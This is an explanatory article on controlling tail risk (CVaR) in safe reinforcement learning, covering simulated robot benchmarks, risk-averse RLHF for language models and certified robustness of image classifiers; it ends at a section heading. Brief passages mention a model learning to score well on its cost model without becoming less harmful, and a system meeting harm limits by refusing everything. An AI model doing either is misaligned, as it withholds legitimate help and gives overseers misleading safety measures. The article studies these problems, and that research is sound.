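Four of the five exceeded even the average budget. Lagrangian training isn't guaranteed to meet the budget when the policy is a neural network, and here it settled at about twice the permitted cost.

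CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), which recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update, is the only method within budget on average, but its worst episodes are worse than SAC-Lagrangian's. The worst tenth of episodes accounts for 13.9 of CPO's mean cost of 19, so the other episodes average only about 5.7. The same calculation for SAC-Lagrangian gives about 40. CPO therefore usually stays well within budget but occasionally goes far over it, while SAC-Lagrangian is moderately over budget most of the time. Someone who pays for total damage over many episodes would prefer CPO if they could accept a robot that hardly reaches any goals.

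The algorithms in this comparison differ in much more than whether they met the budget, so we can't conclude that enforcing an average budget made the tail worse. To test that, someone would have to change only the budget. The gap between the two tails, 139 against 116, also comes from only three training runs per algorithm, with ten tail episodes in each.

CPO's place in the table may not be stable either. When Ray and colleagues tested it, CPO exceeded the budget on nearly every task, while the Lagrangian methods roughly kept to it. Ray and colleagues trained this robot for ten million steps, while Tetteh and Fleming trained it for one million. CPO's low mean cost in the newer study may be partly because the robot hadn't yet learned to do the task.

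PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal, gives a clearer example of a good average with a bad tail. OQ-SAC, a method that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204. Almost all of the cost must therefore have come from the worst 10 episodes in each hundred.

### Tighter limits that made things worse

The obvious response is to constrain the tail directly. Tetteh and Fleming report 38 training runs that tried this in four ways. Of these, 29 were on PointGoal1 and nine were on PointButton1, where the robot has to press the right buttons.

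| Approach | What it changes | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gating | Pursues reward only where a learned predictor expects the robot to stay safe, and elsewhere minimises predicted violations | 13 |
| Budget as state | Gives the policy the remaining budget as an input, and replaces reward with a penalty once it runs out | 4 |
| Tail-driven multiplier | Raises λ according to the worst of the last ten episodes, or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation | 12 |
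| Quantile critic | Predicts a distribution of future cost for each action, and penalises its upper end | 9 |

All four approaches failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, return fell towards zero, while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointGoal1, none of the 17 policies tested on the full set of episodes (one of them unconstrained) was tail-safe. On PointButton1, return was close to zero at every setting and CVaR stayed between 200 and 420. Ordinary TRPO-Lagrangian, which has no tail term, had a CVaR of 110 on PointGoal1 with a return of 25.7, so the methods designed to limit tail risk ended with both lower return and a worse tail.

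Tetteh and Fleming don't isolate the cause, but they suggest that the hazards lie in places the robot has to pass through to do its job, so a penalty that discourages violations also discourages the job. That would explain the lost return but not the rising tail. The tail may rise because a robot with no incentive to reach the goal also has little reason to leave a hazard once it is in one, unless it has learned that leaving stops the cost.

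A separate test with two hazards on the floor fits this idea. The robot achieved nothing, with a return of −0.4, and stayed within budget in 94 of 100 episodes, but the CVaR was 116. The other six episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177, so the robot still spent long stretches in violation. But this was a single training run, and nobody reports having watched what the robot did.

### Safe tails at high speed

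The results were very different for robots that learn to run. In Safety-Gymnasium's locomotion tasks, a simulated body receives reward for moving and incurs a cost of 1 for each time step above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming tested four bodies, and these are the results for the two on which ordinary SAC-Lagrangian had the worst tails.

| Method | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah CVaR | Hopper return | Hopper CVaR |
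|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian, budget 25 | 3,255 | 597 | 1,164 | 97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, stricter budget | 1,693 | within 25 | 1,000 | within 25 |
| WCSAC | 2,756 | 0 | 1,016 | 180 |
| OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| OQ-SAC, penalising mean cost only | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |

WCSAC fits a bell curve to the predicted cost of each action and penalises its upper tail. OQ-SAC penalises the upper part of a predicted distribution without assuming a bell curve. During training, it also tries actions that might turn out better than expected. On HalfCheetah, both methods reduced the tail to zero with a return of more than 2,700.

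Most surprisingly, when Tetteh and Fleming removed the tail term from OQ-SAC and penalised only the average predicted cost (last row), the tail stayed safe in every run and Hopper's return was higher. (The two HalfCheetah returns aren't comparable, because the full method trained for half as long.) SAC-Lagrangian, which uses no tail statistics, also became tail-safe with an average budget of 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, both looser than the 2.5 that would guarantee it. PPO-Lagrangian, which doesn't use them either, became tail-safe on Hopper with a budget of 5 and a return of 1,319, but none of the budgets they tried was enough on HalfCheetah. These stricter budgets had only one training run each, and the return of 1,693 is well below OQ-SAC's.

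So on these tasks, lowering the average cost also lowered the tail. Return needs to be checked too, because a robot can be safe by not doing anything useful. On a third body, Ant, WCSAC and ordinary SAC-Lagrangian were both tail-safe, but WCSAC's return was −683 and SAC-Lagrangian's was 2,909.

### When the tail can be controlled

Tetteh and Fleming argue that a method can control the tail only where episodes that are both safe and productive are frequent. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every episode on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% of episodes on Walker2d, a two-legged runner, with a median return above 2,900 on both. On PointGoal2, a navigation task with more hazards, its safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

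Part of this explanation is true by definition. If ten or more episodes in a hundred cost more than 25, the ten with the highest costs must average more than 25. A tail-safe policy must therefore stay within budget in at least 91 of 100 test episodes, whatever the task. The definition doesn't explain why safe, high-reward episodes are common in one kind of task and rare in the other. A runner can stay just under the speed limit for the whole episode and still earn most of the reward, but a robot crossing a cluttered floor faces a new layout each episode, and in some layouts the hazards may lie on the best route.

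The study can't settle this, because the tail was controlled in every locomotion task and in no navigation task, and the two kinds of task also differ in the robots, the size of the rewards and the shape of the costs. Tetteh and Fleming tried to vary a single factor, the number of hazards on PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while CVaR rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With 16 hazards, return fell to 6.8 and CVaR reached 397. The trend is in the expected direction, but each setting had only one training run, the two-hazard result doesn't fit, and even a single hazard left the tail above budget.

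Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, partly separate the effect of the task from that of the cost. They kept the navigation tasks but replaced the hazard cost with their own, a small penalty for forceful actions plus a spike when the robot's combined sensor readings pass a threshold. On the goal-reaching task, a method that gives extra weight to high-cost episodes had a return of 17.1, compared with 18.8 for PPO-Lagrangian, and its cost in the worst 5% of episodes was 0.05 per step instead of 2.0. So a method can reduce the highest costs even on a navigation task. The mean cost was lower by at least as large a factor, at 0.02 instead of 1.46, although they didn't retune PPO-Lagrangian for the new cost.

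In their results, 18 of 175 trained policies met the budget on average but exceeded it in their worst 5% of episodes. Most combinations of method and task never showed this problem. But each policy had only 20 test episodes, so the worst 5% is a single episode and rarer failures would not appear.

### Violations during training

Tetteh and Fleming's test results describe finished policies. If a robot learns in a real warehouse, the damage it does while learning matters too, and the Lagrangian method can let average cost swing around the budget throughout training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced these swings to the way the multiplier accumulates past violations. The multiplier rises for as long as cost is above the budget, so it peaks just as cost comes back down to the budget. The penalty is then too strong,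 and cost keeps falling. The multiplier shrinks for as long as cost is below the budget, so by the time cost has risen back to the budget, the penalty is too weak and cost overshoots.

Their remedy, taken from control engineering, adds two terms to the multiplier, one for the size of the current violation and one for how fast cost is changing, which lets it respond before a large violation builds up. This damped the swings and greatly reduced violations, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised difficulty for methods with a single multiplier. Tetteh and Fleming also encountered instability. In one run on Ant with an adjustable multiplier, return reached 2,715 during training, but the final policy scored −628. For OQ-SAC they instead used a fixed multiplier chosen separately for each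 task, which brings back the hand-picked penalty that Ray and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Averaging cost over training can hide policies that exceed the budget. Suppose the budget d is 25 and the policy's average cost alternates between 45 and 5 from one round of training to the next. The average over training is 25, which meets the budget, although every second policy exceeds it by 20. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that the usual theoretical guarantees for Lagrangian methods allow this, because they bound the sum of (average cost − d) over all rounds, where negative terms can cancel positive ones. Müller and colleagues instead add up only the positive terms, since careful driving in one round doesn't undo a crash in an earlier one. In the example, the usual sum returns to zero every two rounds, while theirs grows by 20.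 They also present a Lagrangian method and prove that this stricter sum grows more slowly than the number of rounds under it, although the proof covers only problems with finitely many states and actions.

Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the total cost accumulated during training divided by the total number of steps. They acknowledged that a run whose cost swings wildly can get the same figure as a steady one.

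A stricter standard requires every policy that the robot tries during training to meet the budget. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its method meets this standard with high probability. But the paper states that the budget still applies to each policy's average cost, so a robot could meet the standard throughout training and exceed the budget in one episode out of ten.

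### Limits on every episode

For some tasks an average is plainly the wrong requirement. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use the example of landing a plane, where success with probability 0.99 may not be good enough. The strictest requirement, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists among the standard ones, is

P(C ≤ d) = 1

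so that the probability of any episode exceeding the budget is zero. A policy that achieves this also has a CVaR within the budget, and a CVaR within the budget in turn implies that the mean is within it. Neither implication works in reverse.

A designer can also require a chosen share of episodes to stay within budget, a middle option between limiting the average cost and limiting the cost of every episode. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a method called EVO, which fits a curve from the statistics of extreme events to the highest-cost episodes and uses it to estimate where the tail of the cost distribution lies.

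Sootla and colleagues aim to enforce the absolute limit by giving the policy the remaining budget as an extra input. An ordinary policy acts the same way in a given spot whether it has used none of its budget or all of it. With the extra input, the robot can take a shortcut early and become careful when little of the budget is left. Once the budget is gone, a penalty replaces the normal reward for the rest of the episode. In theory the penalty is infinite, but a computer needs a finite number, so in practice the guarantee is only approximate.

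The finite penalty is also the same however far the robot goes over budget, so after the first breach, more violations add no further penalty. If some layouts make breaches unavoidable, the method can reduce how often they happen without reducing how large they are.

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods on PointGoal1, with the same budget of 25 and ten million training steps. It counts the episodes that stayed within budget in the last fifth of training, and averages the return over those episodes only.

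| Method | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8% | 19.2 |
| Sauté | 56.3% | 14.3 |
| Simmer | 85.8% | 12.3 |
| EVO | 98.8% | 3.7 |
| SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.8 |

Sauté, the method designed to keep every episode within budget, did so only a little more than half the time. Simmer, which also tracks the remaining budget but varies the budget during training, did better. SteinGate compares the costs of recent episodes with a distribution the designer considers acceptable. It trains only for reward while the two match closely enough, and otherwise only to reduce cost.

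SteinGate's result partly conflicts with Tetteh and Fleming's. They found no tail-safe policy on the same task, but nearly 99% of SteinGate's episodes were within budget and the robot still did useful work, although its return was less than half of SAC-Lagrangian's. SteinGate had ten times as much training, which may explain some of the difference. But SteinGate treats every cost above 25 as 25, and the share of episodes within budget doesn't reflect how far the others exceed it. The other 1.3% of episodes could push the CVaR above 25, even if the rest cost nothing, if they cost more than about 190 each. That cost is typical of a bad episode for several of the policies Tetteh and Fleming tested.

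## Training a language model on its worst outputs

A cost budget gives less protection with a language model than with a robot. The simulated robots' costs could never be negative, so limiting their mean also capped the tail of high costs. The harm scores used for language models can usually be negative, so negative scores can offset very high ones, and limiting the mean no longer caps the tail.

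Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought cost budgets into RLHF. People compare responses once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness, since a single judgement mixes up the two. A reward model r learns from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model c learns from the harmfulness comparisons. Training then looks for

maximum E[r] − γ × KL, subject to E[c] ≤ τ

where τ is the budget and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model as it was before this stage. The KL term, with weight γ, keeps the model from drifting into odd text that the reward model overrates. The Lagrangian method adjusts the price of cost, as it does for robots.

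Dai and colleagues applied this in three rounds to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and human evaluators found the result both more helpful and less harmful. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset of separate helpfulness and harmfulness judgements, shows that the model's harmfulness scores fell on prompts written to provoke harm. Limiting the average harmfulness score was therefore an improvement over using one score that mixed helpfulness and harmfulness.

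A limit on average cost lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a response as safe if its cost is at most 0. Suppose a model's cost is −10 on 90% of responses and 90 on the other 10%. The average is 0, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though one response in ten is far above the safety threshold. Making the harmless responses even safer would allow the harmful ones to get worse, although it wouldn't help anyone who receives a harmful response.

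The average cost measured during training is only an estimate, so the true average may be over budget. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this with HC-RLHF, a method that tests the trained model on held-out data and returns it only if the average is within budget with high confidence. The paper reports better helpfulness and harmlessness than Safe RLHF. But the test checks only the average, so the model in the example above would pass with a budget even slightly above 0, given a large enough sample.

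### CVaR as a capped worst case

The natural alternative is to train on CVaR, which has a second interpretation that helps explain what such training can achieve. Imagine an opponent who can make bad outcomes more likely, but can multiply any outcome's probability by at most 1/α. Then

CVaR_α(L) = max E[w × L], over all weights w with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

The condition E[w] = 1 makes the new probabilities add up to one. The opponent does best by multiplying the probabilities of the worst share α of outcomes by 1/α and setting the rest to zero, which is the same as averaging over that worst share.

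System B from the first section loses 500 in one case out of 100 and nothing in the rest. At α = 0.1, the opponent can raise the probability of the bad case from 1% to 10%, so the CVaR is 50. At α = 1, the opponent can't change the probabilities, so the CVaR is the mean, 5. The CVaR reaches the maximum, 500, when α is 0.01 or less, because the opponent can then multiply the probability of the bad case by 100, which makes it certain. CVaR therefore lies between the mean and the maximum, and α determines where. Unlike the opponent behind the exponential value, which incurs a growing penalty for changing the probabilities, this one can change them without penalty up to a hard limit.

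This also means that if a deployed model's users change, but no outcome becomes more than ten times as likely as before, the new average loss can't exceed the old CVaR at 10%. The bound doesn't cover outcomes that previously had zero probability, because ten times zero is still zero.

### Fine-tuning on the lowest scores

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for allowing good outputs to offset bad ones. Its method, RA-RLHF, uses one reward model and no separate cost model.

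1. The language model completes a batch of prompts, and a fixed scorer rates each completion.
2. For an initial period, training uses the whole batch, like ordinary RLHF.
3. Training then drops the best-scoring completions, a few more at each round, until only the worst share α remains.
4. For the rest of training, the model learns only from that share.

They tested it on three tasks. In one, the model has to finish a film review positively, however hostile the opening. In the other two, it has to continue internet text without being toxic. The base models were GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), both tiny or old by current standards. These are the average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, where higher is better.

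| Task | Model | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews | GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw comments | GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

RA-RLHF did better in every row. The evidence is weakest for film reviews, where the three GPT-2 runs varied a lot (standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51) and GPT-J had only one run.

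However, this table averages over all completions of the worst prompts, while CVaR would average over the worst completions. A model could therefore do well on the table and still occasionally write something vile after a friendly opening.

The average score doesn't seem to have fallen. On 5,000 test prompts for the film review task, it rose from 1.57 to 1.76 as α fell from 0.4 to 0.2. During training, the average return per token was lower than with ordinary RLHF, but Chaudhary and colleagues attribute this to batches with fewer high-return completions, which the method is designed to produce. The tail and the average probably improved together because cheerful openings already lead to cheerful text, so most of the room for improvement is in the hostile ones.

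RA-RLHF may make text less coherent, which the scores don't measure. One test prompt reads, in part, "This movie was awful. The plot was stupid. The acting". The RA-RLHF model continued "was fantastic and I loved", which gets a good sentiment score but makes little sense. The paper reports perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, and it rose slightly, from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2. But that test used existing positive reviews, so it doesn't measure whether the model's own continuations fit hostile openings.

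### Blindness to success

Without step 2, training on the worst outcomes can fail completely. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) analysed the standard way of training on CVaR and called this failure "blindness to success".

The standard method runs N episodes and keeps those whose return R is at or below the threshold q for the worst share α. It then adjusts the policy in the direction

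(1/(αN)) × Σ (R − q) × ∇log π

where the sum runs over the episodes it kept, and ∇log π is the change to the policy that would make that episode's actions more likely. Every return is compared with q. If all the worst episodes have the same return, q equals that return, every term is zero, and the policy stops changing. The batch may contain excellent episodes, but the method has already thrown them away.

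Their example is a maze in which reaching the target earns 16 points and each step loses one point, up to 32. A short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and, when present, takes an average of 32 points. The expected loss to the guard is only 6.4 points, so the short path is best on average. But the amount the guard takes is exponentially distributed, so in the worst 5% of crossings it averages about 76 points. A longer path avoids the guard and has the best CVaR.

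An agent that never reaches the target loses 32 points, which is still better than the short path's worst 5%, so a risk-averse learner can get stuck wandering. In the experiment, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%, which were the only ones the method kept. In most training steps, every kept episode had the same return of −32, so the agent learned nothing from them.

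Greenberg and colleagues prove that luck is unlikely to solve this. Suppose a share b of episodes all have the same lowest return, and b is greater than α. The probability that the threshold rises above that return at any point in the next n training steps is at most

n × exp(−2N(b − α)²)

A better episode is kept only if fewer than αN episodes in the batch have the lowest return, although the expected number is at least bN. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how likely a sample average is to be far from its expected value, bounds the chance of this shortfall by the exponential term. If the shortfall doesn't happen, the gradient is zero, so the policy stays the same and the next batch has the same chance of a shortfall. Adding up the chances over n steps gives the factor n.

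With α = 0.05, b = 0.25 and 400 episodes per batch, the probability of escape within a million steps is below one in ten million. The bound is much less informative when b is close to α. At b = 0.10, it exceeds 1 after eight steps, so it no longer limits the probability of escape.

To fix this, Greenberg and colleagues start with α at 1, so that training uses every episode, and lower it steadily to the target over the first 80% of training. RA-RLHF adapted this schedule. In the maze, the schedule alone wasn't enough. The agent trained on the successful episodes but still learned the short path, because early training favours whatever is best on average. Greenberg and colleagues also had to oversample bad conditions, meaning more guards and higher payments. Oversampling alone failed too, and the agent learned the long path only when they combined the two.

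In a driving simulation with α = 0.01, the combination reduced the CVaR of cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR method did worse there than training that ignored risk, even on CVaR.

RA-RLHF has no equivalent of the oversampling. The omission probably matters less for film reviews than for the maze, because a cheerful continuation of a hostile review improves both the average and the tail. Exact ties are also unlikely when a classifier gives each text a continuous score. They would be common if the classifier only labelled texts "safe" or "unsafe". If 20% of responses were unsafe and α were 0.05, the worst 5% would all have the same score, so the standard method would stop learning while a fifth of the model's responses were still unsafe.

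### Comparing whole distributions of harm

Choosing α means deciding in advance which part of the tail matters. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a condition on the entire cost distribution. Its method, RAD, aims for a model whose costs are "stochastically smaller" than those of a reference model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. This means the new model is no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost threshold. If it succeeds, the mean, the CVaR at every α, the largest loss and the probability of catastrophe are all no worse than before.

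Few pairs of systems can be ranked this way. Of the four systems in the first section, only A and D can, with D better. RAD therefore uses a softer condition. Write Q(u) for the cost that a share u of a model's responses do not exceed. RAD maximises reward, with the same KL term as Safe RLHF, subject to

∫ w(u) × max(Q_ref(u) − Q_new(u), 0) du ≥ κ, with u running from 0 to 1

The weights w(u) determine how much each part of the distribution counts. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the worst share gives CVaR.

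The softer condition loses much of the original idea, because the max replaces every deterioration with zero. Suppose the reference model's cost is always 0, while the new model's cost is −20 in 90% of responses and 100 in the other 10%. With equal weights the integral is 18, well above the κ of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used, so the new model passes even though its tail is much worse. Its average cost is −8, so it would fail the limit of −10 that they set for Safe RLHF. With equal weights, RAD's condition is therefore looser than a limit on the average. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only when the deteriorations hidden by the max vanish, and say that these typically approach zero near the end of training.

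The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with reward and cost models trained on the BeaverTails data. The next table compares four versions of RAD with Safe RLHF. A positive number means lower cost than Safe RLHF. The cost model judged 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe. The last two columns can use different scales, so only the signs and comparisons within a row's own measure are meaningful.

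| RAD weights | Responses judged safe | Improvement in average cost | Improvement in weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| CVaR | 97% | −12.5 | 56.6 |
| Exponential | 96% | 8.2 | 22.2 |
| Single quantile | 88% | −66.1 | −3.0 |

The CVaR version shows the clearest trade-off so far. It has a better tail than Safe RLHF but a worse average cost, by more than the variation between the three training runs would explain. It also won fewer comparisons on the helpfulness reward.

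The CVaR model had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, but only 3% of its responses were judged unsafe, compared with 7% for Safe RLHF. If its tail improved, the increase in average cost must have come from responses outside the tail, and nearly all of it from responses that still count as safe. Safe RLHF seems to have got its lower average partly by making harmless responses score as even more harmless. Someone who only cares whether a response is harmful would prefer the CVaR model.

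The trade-off isn't inevitable. The exponential version, whose weights rise smoothly towards the worst responses, improved the weighted cost with about the same reward as Safe RLHF and no worse an average cost. (The improvement of 8.2 is smaller than the variation between runs.) The single-quantile version, which depends mainly on the edge of the tail, as value at risk does, did worst in every column.

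All these numbers come from the cost model that also guided the training, so a model could have learned to score well on it without becoming less harmful. Chittepu and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compare responses to HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. The CVaR version's response was less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. Given how much the runs varied, the two did about equally well, so the CVaR version's large advantage in the tail mostly disappeared when both the prompts and the judge changed.

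### Letting the user set the risk level

A hospital and a novelist might want different values of α, and training a separate model for each would be expensive. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained one model that takes α as an input along with the prompt. The objective is the average CVaR over prompts and over a range of risk levels:

maximum of the average, over α and prompts, of CVaR_α(G)

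where G is the reward minus the KL penalty, so CVaR here is the average of the lowest values. In place of sorting responses, they use Rockafellar and Uryasev's second formula, and a small network predicts the edge of the tail for each prompt and α. Another small network uses α to blend five sets of adjustments to the model's weights. This adds about 1% to the size of the smallest model they tested. Telling the untrained model in words to be more careful worked far less well.

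This objective measures a different tail from RA-RLHF's. RA-RLHF pools the whole batch and keeps the worst completions, which will often come from the hardest prompts. Liu and colleagues take the worst responses to each prompt and then average over prompts. Suppose one of ten prompts always gets a response with a loss of 100, and the other nine always get 0. The pooled CVaR at 10% is 100. But the loss never varies within a prompt, so the average of the ten per-prompt CVaRs is 10, the same as the mean. A model that reliably fails one type of user would look no riskier under this objective than under an ordinary average.

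For comparison, they also trained separate RA-RLHF models at fixed risk levels. These are the results for Pythia-70M, a very small model. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Worst 20%, trained at α = 0.1 | Worst 20%, trained at α = 0.9 | Worst 80%, trained at α = 0.1 | Worst 80%, trained at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Toxicity | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |
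| Film reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

At face value, more risk aversion improved the worst outputs on every task and reduced the broader average only for film reviews. The single adjustable model performed almost as well as the fixed models at each level of risk aversion.

But the printed figures can't all be right. For film reviews, the model trained at α = 0.9 averages 0.69 over its worst 60% of responses and 0.89 over its worst 80%. The responses between those cutoffs would have to average 1.49, but the score is a probability and can't exceed 1. On harmful requests, all 20 scores for the fixed-risk models with 2.8 billion parameters are exactly 0.05 above the scores for the 70-million-parameter models. Separately trained models should not differ by a constant, so the larger models' results can't count as independent confirmation. An adjustable risk level may well work, but these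 numbers are weak evidence about its trade-offs.

Liu and colleagues also say they have no rule for choosing α. In one of their examples, a user asks how to make poison to kill their boss. At α = 0.2, the model refuses and suggests legal advice. At 0.8, it also refuses, but adds that a licensed professional should supervise any attempt to make a lethal poison. Here the person who chooses the risk level is not the one who bears the risk. For high-stakes settings, Liu and colleagues recommend restricting users to a validated range of α and logging their choices.

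### When a machine scores the tail

Every method so far relies on a model to score harm, and that model's errors matter most in the tail, where a few responses determine the result. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by using human ratings to choose a cutoff for the harm scores, without retraining the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the language model unchanged, but balances reward against cost as the model writes.

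1. The language model writes several responses to each of a set of prompts. People rate the harm of every response, and the machine scores them too.
2. For each possible cutoff, the method keeps the responses that the machine scores below it, and records the worst human rating among those kept for each prompt.
3. It estimates the CVaR of those worst ratings across prompts, and adds a margin for sampling error.
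4. It picks the loosest cutoff for which that estimate, and the estimate for every stricter cutoff, stays within the target.
5. In use, the system generates responses until one is below the cutoff.

With enough rated prompts, the human CVaR is within the target with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. This holds even if the machine's scores have little to do with human judgement, because the human ratings set the cutoff. But a bad scorer means the method needs more computation. If only one response in 20 passes the cutoff for some prompt, the system has to write 20 on average before it can answer.

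Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 prompts with LLaMA 2 7B, an open model from Meta. They compared three machine scorers whose rank correlations with the "human" ratings were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78. Generating an acceptable response took less computation as the correlation rose. In the comparison they plot, the "human" ratings also had a heavier tail than the machine scores, so a developer who used only the machine scores would have underestimated the worst cases.

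The "human" ratings in this experiment came from Detoxify, a toxicity classifier from the developer Unitary, rather than from people. The machine scorers were versions of Detoxify retrained on biased data. Chaudhary and colleagues used a classifier from the same developer to measure RA-RLHF's success. The two papers therefore used similar classifiers, one to measure harm and the other to stand in for human raters, and neither experiment shows how much such classifiers' scores differ from human judgements in the tail.

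Chen and colleagues also point out that a system can meet any limit on harm by refusing to answer. They set the harm of a refusal to zero, so a system that refuses everything has a mean, CVaR and maximum harm of zero. The same is true of any training method that scores refusals as harmless, and only the reward for helpfulness discourages refusing. Refusals also have drawbacks that a measure of harm leaves out.

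The guarantee applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the rated ones. As the capped reweighting shows, CVaR tolerates some change, but only among outcomes that already occur. Someone trying to break a chatbot will look for prompts that the developer's sample didn't contain, and the developer can't tell from the human ratings how bad the responses to those prompts will be, whatever α above zero they choose.

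## An image classifier made robust to the wrong set of changes

To protect against attackers, adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss over a stated set of inputs instead of the average over a sample's worst outcomes. Developers also use it on chat models, but it is easiest to see how it can go wrong in image classifiers, because people can tell at a glance what an image shows.

Changes to a photo that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed protection against such changes as one optimisation problem:

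min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's adjustable numbers, x an image, y its correct label, δ a change to the image, and S the set of allowed changes. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the most damaging allowed change, and the developer solves the outer minimum by finding the model that such changes damage least. The objective is therefore the average, across images, of the worst case around each one.

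Training repeats three steps.

1. Take a batch of images with their labels.
2. Nudge the pixels of each image in the direction that raises the loss, bring the result back inside S if it has left, and repeat several times.
3. Adjust the model so that it gives the altered images their original labels.

Step 3 assumes that the original label is still correct. Mądry and colleagues chose S to capture "perceptual similarity", and left better notions of similarity to future research. In practice, S usually contains every change up to some size ε, called the radius. For a greyscale image with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a common measure of size is the largest change to any one pixel, so a radius of 0.4 lets every pixel change by up to 0.4. This is large, because at 0.5 an attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier could tell them apart.

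### What a certificate promises

If an attack fails to fool a model, a better attack might still succeed, because the loss an attack finds is only a lower bound on the highest loss that any allowed change can cause. A robustness certificate provides an upper bound on that loss, so it covers even the allowed changes that nobody has tried.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) obtains such a bound partly by passing ranges instead of single numbers through the network. Each pixel starts as the range from x − ε to x + ε. If a unit in the network computes a − b, with a between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Repeating this layer by layer gives limits on the final scores. If the correct label has the highest score even at the least favourable limits, no allowed change can alter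 the answer.

Zhang and colleagues reported a certified error of 12.06% for handwritten digits at a radius of 0.4. For almost 88% of test digits, the model provably gives the correct label under any pixel changes within that radius. The true share may be higher, since certificates are "rigorous but often conservative" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

The guarantee covers only changes to the image the system receives, up to one radius under one measure of size. An attacker may already have altered that image. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) points out that attacked images can also have certificates, so a certificate doesn't show that an image is clean.

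### Two errors and no safe radius

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model can be wrong even when its certificate holds. A model makes a sensitivity error when it changes its answer although people would still give the altered image its old label, and an invariance error when it keeps its answer although people would now give the image a new label. Adversarial training targets sensitivity errors, and rests on the assumption that no allowed change is large enough to alter how people would label the image.

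Their argument that no radius prevents both errors runs as follows.

1. Take an image x, and let x₂ be the nearest image that people would put in a different class.
2. Suppose the distance doesn't match human judgement, so that some image x₁ is farther from x than x₂ is, but people still put x₁ in the same class as x.
3. If the radius is too small to reach x₂, it doesn't reach x₁ either. Training then doesn't require the right answer for x₁, and the model may make a sensitivity error there.
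4. If the radius is large enough to reach x₂, a fully robust model must give x₂ the same answer as x, which is an invariance error.

A model trained with a small radius might still classify x₁ correctly, but a model that is robust over a radius large enough to include x₂ must misclassify x₂.

In one example, someone replaces the goldfinch in a photo with a pineapple. Random noise that changes the image by the same amount, measured by the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, leaves the bird plainly visible. A classifier robust to all changes of that size would have to call the pineapple a goldfinch.

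A distance measure closer to human judgement would reduce the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With a perfect measure, images of the same class would always be closer together than images of different classes, so we could label any image by comparing it with one example of each class.

### Digits that changed their meaning

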